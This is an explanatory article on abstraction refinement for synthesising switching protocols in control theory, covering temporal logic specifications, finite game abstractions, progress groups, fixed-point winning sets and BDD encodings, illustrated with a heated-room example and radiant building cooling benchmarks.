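# Necmiye Ozay and Petter Nilsson on abstraction refinement for switching protocols

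## Choosing when to switch modes so that a requirement is provably met

Abstraction refinement for switching protocols is a method in control theory. It computes when a system should switch operating modes, as a car changes gear or a heater turns on and off, so that the system provably meets a requirement written in a formal language. Petter Nilsson and Necmiye Ozay, both then at the University of Michigan, published it in December 2014 in *Incremental synthesis of switching protocols via abstraction refinement*. The method replaces the continuous system, which has infinitely many states, with a coarse finite model and searches that model for a switching rule that meets the requirement. It refines the model only where it has not yet determined whether such a rule exists.

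According to her profiles at the University of Michigan and at ELLIIT, a Swedish research centre, Ozay received her doctorate in electrical engineering from Northeastern University in 2010 and spent three years as a postdoctoral scholar at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech). She joined Michigan in 2013 and is now a professor of robotics and of electrical and computer engineering. Nilsson later moved to Caltech, which he gives as his address in the software he wrote for the method with Ozay and Lindvall Bulancea.

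In *Switching Protocols for Formal Composition of Low-level Dynamics in Cyber-Physical Systems*, a workshop talk of April 2013, Ozay described how engineers usually design switching controllers. They start from a specification in plain English, rely on intuition and experience, and then test and tune at length, with little or no formal guarantee that the result is correct. Her large-scale example was an aircraft's electric power system, whose switching logic has to reroute power when the flight phase changes or a component fails, shed unimportant loads when generation fails, and accommodate the pilot's requests. A proof would cover every case the model allows, including combinations nobody thought to test, but it is only reliable if the model is accurate.

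### The switched system and the synthesis problem

A switched system has a state x, a list of numbers that describes it at one moment: the temperature of a room, say, or the position and speed of a car. At any time the state follows one of finitely many laws of motion, the modes. In Ozay's notation the law is

dx/dt = f_σ(x, d)

where σ is the number of the active mode, from 1 to N, and d is a disturbance, an influence such as wind or a heat leak that nobody controls but that stays within a known range D. If time passes in steps, the same kind of law gives the next state instead of the rate of change. The controller chooses σ and nothing else.

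Modes can be gears, positions of valves and switches, or complete existing feedback controllers, each good at one job. Liu, Ozay and colleagues (2013), in *Synthesis of Reactive Switching Protocols From Temporal Logic Specifications*, treat an example with four such controllers. Two hold the system near desired operating points, and two move it quickly. Travelling safely back and forth between the two points requires a combination of controllers.

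A switching protocol is a rule that selects the mode based on what the controller has observed of the system. Given the N laws of motion, the disturbance range D, a set X₀ of initial states and a requirement φ, the synthesis problem is to find a protocol under which every trajectory that starts in X₀ satisfies φ, whatever values the disturbance takes within D.

Liu and colleagues add an external environment of traffic lights, obstacles or faults. These do not enter the equations of motion, but the requirement refers to them. For example, a robot in their paper has to stop at once when something crosses its path. The requirement therefore takes the form φₑ → φₛ, meaning that if the environment behaves as the designer assumed, the system behaves as it should.

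A much simpler system, made up for illustration and not taken from the literature, is enough to show most of the mechanism. A room has a heater with two modes, and x' is the temperature one time step later:

- on: x' = x + 0.05(30 − x)
- off: x' = x + 0.05(10 − x)

In each step the temperature moves a twentieth of the way to 30 degrees if the heater is on, or to 10 degrees if it is off. The model holds only between 18 and 24 degrees, so a protocol must keep the room in that range. There is no disturbance. The temperature must eventually stay between 20 and 21.5 degrees. Neither mode achieves this alone, because the temperature would keep moving toward 30 or 10 degrees.

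### Writing the requirement down

"Eventually stays" has to mean something exact before anyone can prove it. The language for this is linear temporal logic (LTL), which Amir Pnueli introduced in 1977 for reasoning about programs. Its smallest parts are atomic propositions, statements that are true or false of a single state, such as "x is at least 20". Formulas combine them with "not", "or" and two operators about time, "next" and "until". "Eventually p", written ◇p, abbreviates "true until p". "Always p", written □p, abbreviates "not eventually not p". For the room:

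- □(18 ≤ x ≤ 24): the temperature never leaves the range from 18 to 24.
- ◇(x ≥ 20): the room reaches 20 degrees at some time, and may cool down again afterwards.
- ◇□(20 ≤ x ≤ 21.5): from some moment on, the temperature stays between 20 and 21.5 for good. This is the requirement of the example.
- □◇(x ≤ 21): however long one has waited, the temperature will be at or below 21 degrees again.

The order of the two symbols matters. A room that swings between 19 and 23 degrees forever passes through the band from 20 to 21.5 infinitely often, so it satisfies □◇ for that band but violates ◇□. Testing cannot decide ◇□ even in principle, because after any finite record of temperatures the room may still settle in the band for good or drift out of it.

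LTL formulas describe sequences, so Liu and colleagues convert each continuous trajectory into one. They record which propositions hold at the start and add a new entry each time that set changes. They also drop the "next" operator, because continuous time has no next moment.

### From a continuous system to a finite game

Abstraction-based synthesis partitions the state space into finitely many regions, solves a game on the resulting finite model, and carries the winning strategy back to the real system.

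The partition has to respect the propositions, so that two states in one region never differ on a proposition in the requirement. For the room, three regions are enough to begin with: cold (18 to just under 20), target (20 to 21.5) and warm (above 21.5, up to 24). The finite model, or abstraction, then receives a transition from one region to another under a mode whenever at least one state in the first region can move to the second. The equations of the heater give these ranges for the next temperature:

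| Region now | Heater on | Heater off |
|---|---|---|
| cold | 18.6 to 20.5: cold or target | 17.6 to 19.5: cold or out of range |
| target | 20.5 to 21.925: target or warm | 19.5 to 20.925: cold or target |
| warm | 21.925 to 24.3: warm or out of range | 20.925 to 23.3: target or warm |

Every entry has two possible outcomes. The room itself is perfectly predictable, but the model is nondeterministic because each region covers a range of temperatures. With the heater off, a room at 20.2 degrees cools to 19.69 and is then cold, while a room at 21.2 degrees, in the same region, cools to 20.64 and is still on target. A disturbance would widen the ranges and add outcomes. Liu and colleagues treat both sources of uncertainty as the work of an adversary.

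In continuous time a trajectory can only pass into a neighbouring region, so their algorithm examines each face that two regions share. It omits the transition if it can verify that no trajectory in the given mode flows through that face, and includes it otherwise. An inconclusive check therefore adds a transition that the real system may never make. These extra transitions can cause the algorithm to miss a solution, but any solution it finds is still correct for the real system.

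The second step is a game in which one player chooses the mode and an opponent chooses which of the possible regions comes next. A strategy for the first player wins if every sequence of regions the opponent can produce satisfies the formula. Since the opponent can do everything the real system can do, and usually more, a strategy that wins on the model also works on the real system. The converse does not hold. In the room example, the opponent can answer "on" with warm and "off" with cold from the target region, so no strategy on this model keeps the room on target. Yet the real room can be controlled by turning the heater on below 20.8 degrees and off from 20.8 upwards. Inside the band this rule leads to temperatures between 20.26 and 21.26, and from anywhere between 18 and 24 the room enters the band within four steps. The three regions are too coarse to express a switch at 20.8, and the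 refinement procedure automates repairs such as cutting the target region into smaller pieces. The opponent can also answer "on" with cold forever, which the real room cannot do. Progress groups rule this out by listing regions that the real system must eventually leave.

Liu and colleagues needed a finer partition in their own thermostat example. The thermostat has four modes (on, off, heating up and cooling down) and two state variables, the temperatures of the room and the heater. Twelve regions were enough for a protocol that reaches the goal, a room between 18 and 20 degrees with the heater between 20 and 22. For a protocol that stays there, they divided the goal region into six. Their algorithm takes a partition as input and computes its transitions, so they had to choose the finer partition themselves.

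Solving the game for arbitrary LTL formulas takes too much computation to be practical. They therefore restrict themselves to a fragment called Generalized Reactivity (1), or GR(1), in which assumptions imply guarantees and each side combines three kinds of condition: on the initial state, on what always holds, and on what holds infinitely often. The time to solve such a game grows polynomially with the number of states. The pattern ◇□ is not among the three, and the thermostat problem consisted of two problems, reaching and staying, each with its own protocol.

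The solution of a game is a finite automaton, a machine with memory that takes the current region and the environment's state and returns a mode. In the third step, the controller runs this automaton alongside the real system and selects a mode again whenever the region or the environment changes. The thermostat needed 32 automaton states for reaching and 8 for staying. A robot among fixed obstacles and crossing objects needed 161 states, and it needed 37,628 with a moving obstacle.

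A trajectory might cross boundaries infinitely often in a finite time, which control theorists call Zeno behaviour. The automaton's sequence of regions then no longer describes the whole run. The correctness theorem of Liu and colleagues assumes that this does not happen, and they give a sufficient condition for ruling it out. Suppose that, for every cycle in the automaton that passes through different regions, no single point touches all the regions of the cycle. Each lap then takes at least some minimum time, so Zeno behaviour cannot occur, provided the environment does not change infinitely often in a finite time either.

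### Why checking a finished controller is easier

Checking whether a given rule works, such as "on below 20.8, off from 20.8 upwards", is verification. The rule already fixes every choice of mode, so one only has to check whether all remaining behaviour satisfies the formula. Ozay points out that verification is the special case of synthesis in which the system has one mode.

With several modes, the task is to decide, for each state, whether there is a way to choose modes that meets the requirement whatever the outcome. Mode choices and outcomes alternate for as long as the system runs. In verification, one trajectory that breaks the requirement shows that the finished controller is wrong, but in synthesis it rules out only the protocols that permit it. To show that the problem has no solution, one must show that every protocol permits such a trajectory.

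If the finite model is deterministic and there is no environment, the opponent has no choices and the game reduces to model checking, the standard automatic verification technique. The model checker tries to prove that no run meets the requirement, and the run it returns as a counterexample is the control plan. *Synthesis of Switching Protocols from Temporal Logic Specifications*, an earlier version of the 2013 work, presented both model checking and game solving. Liu and colleagues note that model checking has highly optimised software and a running time linear in the number of states, but it needs transitions that the controller can enforce under every disturbance, and there may be too few of those to solve the problem. Nondeterministic models are easier to obtain but require solving a game.

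### The work up to December 2014

Abstraction refinement comes from verification. In *Counterexample-guided Abstraction Refinement*, Clarke, Grumberg and colleagues (2000) start from an abstract model of a program and look for a run that violates the requirement. If the violation is spurious, meaning that it exists only in the model, they use it to refine the model. Peter and Mattmüller, in *Component-based Abstraction Refinement for Timed Controller Synthesis*, applied refinement to controller synthesis for real-time systems with safety requirements. They bound the set of valid controllers from above and below, so the search can stop early whether or not a valid controller exists.

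Control researchers were using both the finite model and the game by 2012. In *Temporal Logic Control of Switched Affine Systems*, Nilsson, Özay and colleagues (2012) used them to balance fuel between an aircraft's tanks when outside events, not the controller, set the mode. In June of that year, Yordanov, Tůmová and colleagues (2012) published a similar scheme in *Temporal Logic Control of Discrete-Time Piecewise Affine Systems*, for systems whose law of motion is linear plus a constant in each part of the state space. They partition the range of control inputs as well as the states. The controller has fewer choices in a switched system because the mode is its only input.

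The main novelty of the July 2013 paper by Liu, Ozay, Ufuk Topcu and Richard Murray was that the protocol responds to the environment while the system runs. *Computing Augmented Finite Transition Systems to Synthesize Switching Protocols*, by Ozay, Liu and colleagues (2013), added information about progress to the finite models and defined when one model refines another, so that a strategy found on an abstract model guarantees one for the continuous system. A refinement loop needs this ordering of models to keep the results it has already established.

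In a talk on 18 April 2013, Ozay listed such a loop for synthesis as ongoing work and showed a diagram that already sorted the states into winning, losing and candidate sets. Nilsson and Ozay presented the procedure at the IEEE Conference on Decision and Control in Los Angeles in December 2014. Each round can end with a protocol, a certificate that no protocol exists, or a suggested refinement and a partial solution that the next round can build on. Nilsson and Ozay acknowledged that the rounds may never end, and tried the procedure on two simple examples.

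## Finite models with guarantees of progress

In the three-region model of the heated room, the opponent can keep a cold room cold forever, even with the heater on, by repeating the transition from cold to itself. The real temperature rises from 18 to 18.6, 19.17, 19.71 and 20.23, so the room leaves the cold region within four steps. A game solver that uses only the transitions must allow the endless loop, so it finds no protocol for ◇(x ≥ 20) from a cold start, although leaving the heater on is enough.

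A finer partition removes this loop. Every step from the cold region is longer than 0.5 degrees, so a cell narrower than that has no transition to itself under "on", and five cells of 0.4 degrees would be enough. But if the controller acted ten times as often, each step would be about a tenth as long, and the region would need at least 37 cells just to record that a heated room warms up.

Loops can also run through several cells. In her 2013 talk, Ozay drew two neighbouring cells and a flow that crosses their common face in one direction at one end and in the opposite direction at the other. The model then has transitions both ways, so a run of the model can go back and forth forever, though every real trajectory passes through the cells and leaves. She called this a spurious cycle.

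Sometimes no finite partition is enough to prove progress. Pnueli (2008), in *Verification of Progress Properties*, gives the example of a program that subtracts 1 from a natural number y until y reaches 0. The program always ends, but y can start at any value, so its runs can be arbitrarily long. A finite model with n states must repeat a state in any run longer than n steps, and it can then repeat that loop forever, so every finite model of the program has a run that never ends.

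Kesten and Pnueli introduced the remedy in 2000. In *Verification by Augmented Finitary Abstraction*, they added a progress monitor to the program before abstracting it. For the countdown, the monitor records at each step whether y decreased, increased or stayed the same. Since y is a natural number, it cannot decrease infinitely often unless it also increases infinitely often. The monitor includes this condition, and the finite model keeps it, which rules out the endless run. They proved that their method is complete for temporal logic, meaning that for any temporal property the program has, some augmented finite model can establish it. Their result concerns verification, where there is no mode to choose.

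### The augmented finite transition system

Ozay and her colleagues use augmented finite transition systems for synthesis. An augmented finite transition system adds a progress-group map to an ordinary finite transition system. Ozay credits Kesten and Pnueli with the idea behind the model.

| Component | Meaning | In the heated room |
|---|---|---|
| Q | finite set of states, one for each cell | cold, target, warm, out of range |
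| Q₀ | initial states | cold, target, warm |
| A | actions, here the modes | on, off |
| → | transitions, each from a state under an action to a state | cold, under "on", to target |
| Π and L | propositions, and a label for each state listing those that hold there | "20 ≤ x ≤ 21.5" holds in target only |
| 𝒢 | progress-group map: for each action, a list of sets of states | {cold} for "on", {warm} for "off" |

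A set G belongs to 𝒢(a) if the system cannot remain in G forever while it uses only action a. In LTL, each such group imposes the condition

¬◇□(in G and a)

meaning that there is no moment after which the system is always in G and always uses a. The system may return to G any number of times as long as it keeps leaving, and the condition also holds if the controller keeps changing to another mode. An equivalent form is □◇(not in G, or not a). Conditions of the form "infinitely often" are among those that GR(1), the tractable fragment of LTL, allows as assumptions.

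The game on the augmented model therefore has the requirement ψ → φ, where ψ collects the conditions from all progress groups and φ is the original requirement. The laws of motion guarantee ψ, so the controller cannot satisfy the requirement by making ψ false, as it could with some other assumptions. Schmuck, Thejaswini and colleagues (2023), in *Solving Two-Player Games under Progress Assumptions*, call this an augmented game and study which kinds of assumption keep it in the same complexity class as the original game.

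With the two groups in the table, three cells are enough to prove that the room temperature reaches the target region from anywhere between 18 and 24 degrees. The protocol turns the heater on when the room is cold and off when it is warm. The temperature can then only stay in its current region or enter the target, and the groups rule out staying forever. The requirement ◇□(20 ≤ x ≤ 21.5) still fails on this model because progress groups do not prevent the opponent from moving the temperature out of the target region.

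A guarantee of progress can hold for each of two modes but fail when the controller switches between them. The room's temperature must eventually leave the target region if the heater stays on, and also if it stays off. Yet a controller that alternates between the modes can keep it there forever, as the rule with a switch at 20.8 degrees does. Liu and colleagues therefore define a cell as transient for a set of modes if every trajectory eventually leaves it, however the controller switches within that set.

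Liu and colleagues need guarantees of progress because their protocols react to an external environment. In their model, either the environment or the system moves at each turn, so the environment could keep a robot in one cell by changing repeatedly. In their example, a robot must visit three places infinitely often in a 10-by-10 square, which is divided into unit squares that are each cut into two triangles. Every triangle is transient under each driving mode, meaning that a robot that stays in one mode eventually leaves the triangle. When Liu and colleagues left these facts out, the problem had no solution on the model.

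Some planning methods assume that the system never follows a loop forever if the model has a way out. This fairness assumption is reasonable when every transition has a positive probability. Rousse, Meyer and Dimarogonas (2017), in *Using progress sets on non-deterministic transition systems for multiple UAV motion planning*, explain why it is unsafe for a dynamical system. A cell's transition to itself may correspond to an equilibrium, where the real system stays at rest, and a cycle of cells may correspond to a stable orbit. Each group therefore needs its own proof that the system cannot stay in it forever. Rousse and colleagues also generalise the definition of a group by pairing each state with its own action, so that a group can describe a local strategy. They tested the approach on a surveillance task with two drones.

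### Computing transitions and progress groups

For a system in continuous time, the algorithm starts with transitions between all neighbouring cells and deletes those it can prove impossible. Take a flat face between two cells, and let n be the direction perpendicular to it that points out of the first cell. If

n · f_a(x, d) ≤ 0

for every point x on the face and every disturbance d in D, then the velocity in mode a never points outwards there. No trajectory leaves through the face, and the algorithm deletes the transition. In a continuous-time version of the heater, with dx/dt = 0.05(30 − x) under "on", the temperature at the 20-degree boundary rises by 0.5 degrees per unit of time. The transition from target to cold disappears and the one from cold to target remains.

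The test for transience looks for a certificate, a smooth function B and a number ε > 0 such that

∇B(x) · f_a(x, d) ≤ −ε

for every x in the cell and every d in D. The left side is the rate at which B changes along a trajectory. As long as the trajectory stays in the cell, B falls by at least ε per unit of time. But B has a lower bound on a bounded cell, so the trajectory must leave. For the cold region, B(x) = −x and ε = 0.5 work. B can fall only from −18 to −20, which means that the room leaves within four units of time. To cover a set of modes, one function B has to satisfy the inequality in all of them, and switching among them then cannot stop its fall. A progress group of several cells needs a proof that their union is transient.

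The difficulty of these tests depends on the laws of motion. If velocity is a linear function of the state plus a constant (an affine law) and the cells have flat faces, a linear expression reaches its maximum at a corner, so it is enough to check the corners of the face and of the disturbance range. The search for a linear B then becomes a linear program, a standard optimisation problem with fast solvers.

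Under an affine law without a disturbance, a closed, bounded and convex cell is transient exactly when it contains no equilibrium. If a trajectory stayed in such a cell forever, its average velocity over longer and longer periods would tend to zero, because the cell is bounded. Under an affine law the average velocity equals the velocity at the average position, which lies in the cell. The cell would therefore contain a point of zero velocity, which is an equilibrium. The heater's equilibria are at 30 degrees for "on" and 10 for "off", so the whole range from 18 to 24 is transient under either mode alone.

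For polynomial laws of motion, both tests ask whether a polynomial is nonnegative on a region that polynomial inequalities describe. Quantifier elimination, an algebraic procedure, can decide this but is very slow on larger problems. Ozay and colleagues instead use sum-of-squares relaxations in their 2013 paper with Pavithra Prabhakar. If the region consists of the points where g₁(x) ≥ 0, …, g_m(x) ≥ 0, they look for an identity

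p(x) = s₀(x) + s₁(x)g₁(x) + … + s_m(x)g_m(x)

in which every s is a sum of squares of polynomials. Such an identity proves that p is nonnegative on the region, since no term on the right can be negative there. In the heater example, p(x) = 0.05(30 − x) − 0.5 has to be nonnegative where 20 − x ≥ 0, and p(x) = 0.05(20 − x) shows this at once. In general, a computer finds the polynomials by semidefinite programming, a form of convex optimisation. Liu and colleagues used this technique for their example with four feedback controllers and obtained a protocol with 55 automaton states.

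The search can fail even if the inequality is true, because some nonnegative polynomials are not sums of squares and the solver considers only polynomials up to a chosen degree. If the test for transience is inconclusive, the algorithm leaves out the progress group. Like an extra transition, this omission may cause the algorithm to miss a protocol but not to accept a wrong one.

Tests for transitions are conclusive in discrete-time affine systems, because an affine law maps a cell with flat faces to another set with flat faces, and linear inequalities decide whether that set meets a given cell. In *Efficient control synthesis for augmented finite transition systems*, Sun, Ozay and colleagues (2014) define when an abstraction of a given fidelity is minimal and show how to compute minimal abstractions exactly for switched affine systems. They apply their framework to two building temperature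 control problems. Progress groups remain useful because even an exact model of the heated room would contain the loop from cold to cold, since a real room at 18 degrees does make that move.

### From the coarse model to the real system

Ozay and colleagues define a preorder on augmented systems, a relation that allows one to say that one model refines another. Let β be the map that takes each state of the fine model to the coarse state that contains it. It must preserve initial states and labels, and satisfy two further conditions:

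- Whenever the fine model has a transition from q to q' under a, the coarse model has one from β(q) to β(q') under a.
- For every progress group of the coarse model under a, the fine model has a progress group under a that contains all the pieces of all the cells in the coarse group.

The coarse model may thus have extra transitions and lack some progress groups. If a designer cuts the cold region into five pieces, the fine model needs a group under "on" that contains all five. A separate group for each piece would not satisfy the definition, because in general a run could circulate among the pieces without staying in any of them.

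Suppose now that a strategy wins on the coarse model. It also wins on the fine model, for the following reasons.

1. The controller looks up the coarse cell β(q) that contains the current fine state q, and uses the mode that the coarse strategy selects.
2. Every transition of the fine model has a counterpart in the coarse model, so the resulting sequence of coarse cells follows transitions that the coarse model allows.
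3. The sequence also respects the coarse progress groups. If it stayed in one of them forever under a, the fine run would stay forever in the pieces of that group under a. The fine model has a progress group that contains all these pieces and rules this out.
4. The sequence is therefore a legal run of the coarse model under a winning strategy, and it satisfies φ.
5. The labels agree, so the fine run satisfies φ too.

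The same argument works if the real system replaces the fine model. Then β assigns each point of the state space to its cell, the tests on faces ensure that the model includes every real move, and the certificates justify the progress groups. The relation also carries over from one refinement to the next, so a strategy remains valid however many times the designer splits the cells.

In continuous time the argument also requires that there be no Zeno behaviour, because step 4 guarantees nothing after a trajectory has crossed infinitely many boundaries in a finite time. If an automaton fails the test that Liu and colleagues apply to its cycles, they suggest considering only the parts of the boundaries through which trajectories can leave, computing a new abstraction, or adding a requirement that forbids the offending cycles. Sun and colleagues give a procedure for protocols that a digital controller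 can run. A controller that selects modes only at fixed sampling times cannot switch infinitely often in a finite time.

Failure on the coarse model, by contrast, does not by itself show that the real program fails. Pnueli's lecture gives an example of each outcome. The countdown program does end, but this cannot be proved from its finite model without a monitor. Another program starts with y = 0 and keeps adding 1, and its requirement is that y stays between 0 and 10. This cannot be proved from a model that records only the sign of y, and here the requirement is false. Proving that no protocol exists requires a separate calculation that resolves the uncertainty in the controller's favour, which is how Nilsson and Ozay obtain the losing set.

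## How the model is refined step by step

The winning set W comes from the ordinary game on the finite model, where the controller chooses only the mode. It contains the regions from which the controller can guarantee the requirement. The losing set L comes from a second game on the same model, where the controller also chooses the outcome. It contains the regions from which the requirement fails even then. All other regions are undecided, because some outcomes satisfy the requirement, others can break it, and the model is too coarse to show which ones the real system produces.

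Nilsson and Ozay built their 2014 procedure as a loop around these sets. The steps below use the stopping conditions from the diagram Ozay showed in 2013, and X₀ denotes the set of initial states.

1. Divide the state space into a few regions and compute the transitions and progress groups.
2. Compute W, L and a candidate set, which holds the undecided regions worth splitting.
3. If W contains all of X₀, extract a switching protocol and stop.
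4. If L contains any part of X₀, stop, because no protocol exists. The same verdict follows if part of X₀ lies outside W and no candidates remain.
5. Otherwise split candidate regions, update the model and return to step 2 with the W and L already found.

A losing region stays losing however finely it is divided. Every real trajectory that starts there corresponds to a run of the coarse model, and every such run violates the requirement, whatever modes the controller uses. Refinement can only remove runs, because it deletes transitions that the real system never makes and may add progress groups. Winning regions also stay winning, because a strategy for the coarse model still works on a finer one.

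W and L therefore only grow from round to round, so each round can reuse the previous partial solution, treating the old W as already won and searching outwards from it.

### Winning sets as fixed points

The basic operation in these calculations is computing a predecessor set. Pre(X) contains every region from which some mode forces the next region to lie in X. A looser version, Pre∃(X), contains every region from which some mode *may* lead into X.

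To find where the controller can satisfy □B, start with the regions in B and repeatedly discard those from which no mode forces the system to stay in what is left:

V₁ = B, Vₖ₊₁ = B ∩ Pre(Vₖ)

To find where it can reach a set Z, start with Z and repeatedly add predecessors:

X₁ = Z, Xₖ₊₁ = Xₖ ∪ Pre(Xₖ)

The first computation shrinks a set and the second enlarges one. Both stop at a fixed point after finitely many steps, because the model has finitely many regions.

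The expanding computation uses progress groups. The cold region of the heated room has a transition to itself under "on", so it is not in Pre(target), and the second formula alone would never add it. The algorithm therefore also adds regions of a progress group if the controller, using only the group's modes, can keep the system among them until it enters X. The system must eventually enter X because it cannot stay in those regions forever and can only leave them by entering X.

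In joint work with Jun Liu, Nilsson and Ozay extended the procedure to requirements of the form

φ = □A ∧ ◇□B ∧ □◇C₁ ∧ … ∧ □◇Cₘ

The specification requires the system never to leave A, to eventually stay in B for good, and to visit each of the sets C₁ to Cₘ infinitely often. Unlike GR(1), this form of specification includes ◇□ ("eventually always"), so one protocol can make the system reach a goal and stay there.

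The general method for LTL translates the formula into an automaton and solves the game on the product of that automaton with the model, which can be expensive. The form above avoids the product. Lindvall Bulancea, Nilsson and Ozay (2018), in *Nonuniform abstractions, refinement and controller synthesis with novel BDD encodings*, give the winning set for its last two parts as a nested fixed point on the model itself:

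Win = μV₂ νV₁ ⋂ᵢ μV₀ [ Pre(V₂) ∪ (B ∩ Cᵢ ∩ Pre(V₁)) ∪ (B ∩ Pre(V₀)) ]

μ marks a computation that starts with the empty set and grows, and ν marks one that starts with all regions and shrinks. The formula is easiest to read from the inside out.

- V₀ grows backwards from Cᵢ through B. It collects the regions from which the controller can reach Cᵢ without leaving B.
- V₁ shrinks. A visit to Cᵢ counts only if the controller can then remain in V₁, from which it can reach every other goal too. The regions that survive allow an endless tour of the goals inside B.
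- V₂ grows outwards from those regions and adds the places from which the controller can get to them. This corresponds to the "eventually" in ◇□B.

For □A, the algorithm first computes the largest subset of A in which the controller can keep the system, then restricts all other computations to that subset.

The losing set comes from the same kind of computation, applied to the negated requirement ◇¬A ∨ □◇¬B ∨ ◇□¬C₁ ∨ … ∨ ◇□¬Cₘ. A region is in the losing set if this formula holds for every choice of modes and every outcome. Since the modes may now change arbitrarily, only a progress group that covers all modes can help the proof.

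To obtain the protocol, the algorithm records which modes worked at each predecessor step. If the requirement is to reach a set or stay in one, the current region usually determines the mode. If there are several sets to visit, the controller also has to store which one comes next.

### Choosing what to split

In verification, a spurious counterexample shows where the model is too coarse. A lost game does not provide a single such run, because the opponent may have to respond differently to each strategy. The procedure instead uses the places where the fixed-point computations got stuck, with one rule for each kind of computation.

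If an expanding computation ends at X∞, the candidates are Pre∃(X∞) \ X∞. From these regions some mode may lead into the result but does not force the system into it, and a smaller piece of the region might do better. If a contracting computation starts at V₁ and ends at V∞, the candidates are V₁ \ V∞, the regions that it discarded. In a nested computation the procedure collects candidates from every level, because a larger set at an inner level can only enlarge the final result. (The running text of the 2018 paper has the two rules the wrong way round, while a figure caption there has them right. An expanding computation discards nothing, so the swapped rule would never produce a candidate.)

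In the heated room, A is the range from 18 to 24 degrees and B is the target region from 20 to 21.5. The controller can keep the temperature within A from all three regions, so □A contributes no candidates. The computation for □B starts with the target region and immediately discards it, because "on" may lead to warm and "off" to cold. The expanding computation then has no region to start from, so W is empty. All three regions are undecided, but only the target region is a candidate.

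Suppose the procedure cuts it in the middle, at 20.75 degrees:

| Piece | Mode | Temperature one step later |
|---|---|---|
| 20 to 20.75 | on | 20.5 to 21.21 |
| 20.75 to 21.5 | off | 20.21 to 20.93 |

Both results lie inside the band, so in the second round the contracting computation keeps both pieces. The expanding computation then adds the cold and warm regions through their progress groups. W now covers 18 to 24 degrees, and the loop stops with a protocol that turns the heater on below 20.75 degrees and off at or above it. Any cut between about 20.53 and 21.05 degrees would also work.

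With a narrower band, the first round would instead prove that no protocol exists. If the temperature had to settle between 20 and 20.3 degrees, every step from inside the band would leave it, rising to at least 20.5 with the heater on or falling below 19.8 with it off. No run of the model could spend two consecutive steps in the band, even with favourable outcomes, so every region would be losing.

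### When the loop does not end

The fixed-point algorithms are sound (every region they return is winning) and complete (they return every winning region). For reaching a set, the soundness proof shows that the controller can force the system from each layer into the previous one, either in one step or through a progress group. For completeness, if the controller can guarantee arrival from a region within K steps, the region appears by the Kth layer. If it can guarantee arrival but no bound on the number of steps, the guarantee must depend on a progress group, and the algorithm adds those regions too.

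Both properties concern the game on the finite model. The first model of the heated room has an empty winning set, and a complete algorithm correctly returns the empty set, although the real room can be controlled from every temperature in the range. Completeness does not imply that further rounds will determine whether the real system can be controlled, and the loop can run forever.

Disturbances are one reason, because the losing set is computed assuming favourable outcomes, and the model does not separate outcomes caused by disturbances from those caused by coarse regions. If a draught can raise or lower the room's temperature by up to 0.8 degrees in each step, the next temperature under either mode can lie anywhere in a range 1.6 degrees wide. The band from 20 to 21.5 is only 1.5 degrees wide, so no protocol can guarantee that the room stays there. But a favourable draught could keep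 it there, so the target region never becomes losing. Its pieces remain candidates in every round, and the procedure keeps cutting them even though no suitable protocol exists.

Even without a disturbance, the loop may run forever if X₀ extends exactly to the edge of the largest possible winning set and no cut ever falls on that edge.

Lindvall Bulancea and colleagues therefore state the problem without a fixed X₀. They enlarge the winning set round by round until it is big enough for the user or they have a certificate that it cannot grow. A user who stops early still has a correct protocol for the winning set found so far, so non-termination is less of a problem in practice.

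### Radiant cooling in buildings

Lindvall Bulancea and colleagues tested the procedure on models of buildings in which chilled water runs through concrete slabs to cool the rooms. The controller can only open or close the flow through each slab. The temperature Tᵢ of a room or slab follows

cᵢ dTᵢ/dt = Σⱼ (Tⱼ − Tᵢ)/Rᵢⱼ + kᵢ

where cᵢ is its heat capacity, Rᵢⱼ the thermal resistance between it and neighbour j, and kᵢ a constant heat gain. (The paper prints the difference with the opposite sign, which would make heat flow from cold to warm.) The neighbours include the outside air and the water supply, both at constant temperature. A building with r rooms and s slabs has r + s state variables and 2ˢ modes.

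The requirement, ◇□B, is that from starting temperatures between 20 and 28 degrees, all rooms must eventually stay between 22 and 25 degrees and all slabs between 21 and 27. Lindvall Bulancea and colleagues refined the model of each building 2,000 times, which produced about 2,000 cells. A uniform grid of that size over four temperatures would have fewer than seven intervals along each axis, each more than a degree wide. Refinement instead makes the cells small where the fixed-point computations stopped making progress and leaves them large elsewhere.

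### Storing the model in binary decision diagrams

The simplest way to store such a model is as a list of transitions, each with a starting cell, a mode and a next cell. Computing predecessors then requires searching the list repeatedly, unless the program uses more memory to store intermediate results.

Lindvall Bulancea and colleagues compare the list with binary decision diagrams (BDDs). A BDD represents a yes-or-no function of several bits as a graph. Each node tests one bit, and parts of the graph that are identical appear only once. If every cell has a code made of bits, a BDD can represent a set of cells by answering "yes" for exactly their codes. A second BDD, T, represents all transitions at once, with bits for the starting cell q, the mode u and the next cell q′. The predecessor set then becomes a logical formula,

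Pre(X)(q) = ∃u ∀q′ ( ¬T(q, u, q′) ∨ X(q′) )

and the program evaluates it for all cells together. It has to exclude codes that belong to no cell or mode.

The size of a BDD depends heavily on the codes given to the cells. The usual choice, which the paper calls the log encoding, numbers the cells and writes each number in binary. When a cell splits, one half keeps the old number and the other takes the next free one, so neighbouring cells can have unrelated codes. The paper introduces the split encoding, in which both halves keep the original cell's code and differ only in one added bit.

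The heated room shows the difference. Its four original regions have two-bit codes, and cutting the target region makes a third bit necessary:

| Region | Before the cut | Log encoding | Split encoding |
|---|---|---|---|
| cold | 00 | 000 | 000 |
| target, lower half | 01 | 001 | 010 |
| target, upper half | 01 | 100 | 011 |
| warm | 10 | 010 | 100 |
| out of range | 11 | 011 | 110 |

In the split encoding, the target is every code that starts with 01, which a BDD with two nodes can recognise. In the log encoding, the target is the codes 001 and 100, which take five nodes to recognise if the bits are tested from left to right. The disadvantage of the split encoding is its longer codes. The log encoding needs 11 bits for 2,000 cells, while the split encoding adds a bit whenever the partition reaches a new depth, even if only one small corner of the state space is that deep.

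The split encoding was faster than the log encoding in the benchmarks. The order from slowest to fastest was the same for all building layouts except one, in which a room had no slab to control it: log encoding, log encoding with reordered bits, split encoding, split encoding with reordered bits. In a second test, on one building after 500 to 4,000 rounds, the time for the reordered split encoding grew almost in proportion to the number of transitions. In an hour of refinement on the same building, the split encoding completed a few hundred more rounds than the log encoding. It used about twice as many BDD nodes, but total memory use was only 2% higher after 2,000 rounds and 10% higher after 3,000. These tests measure computation speed and do not show how many rounds a building needs before the winning set covers a prescribed range of temperatures.

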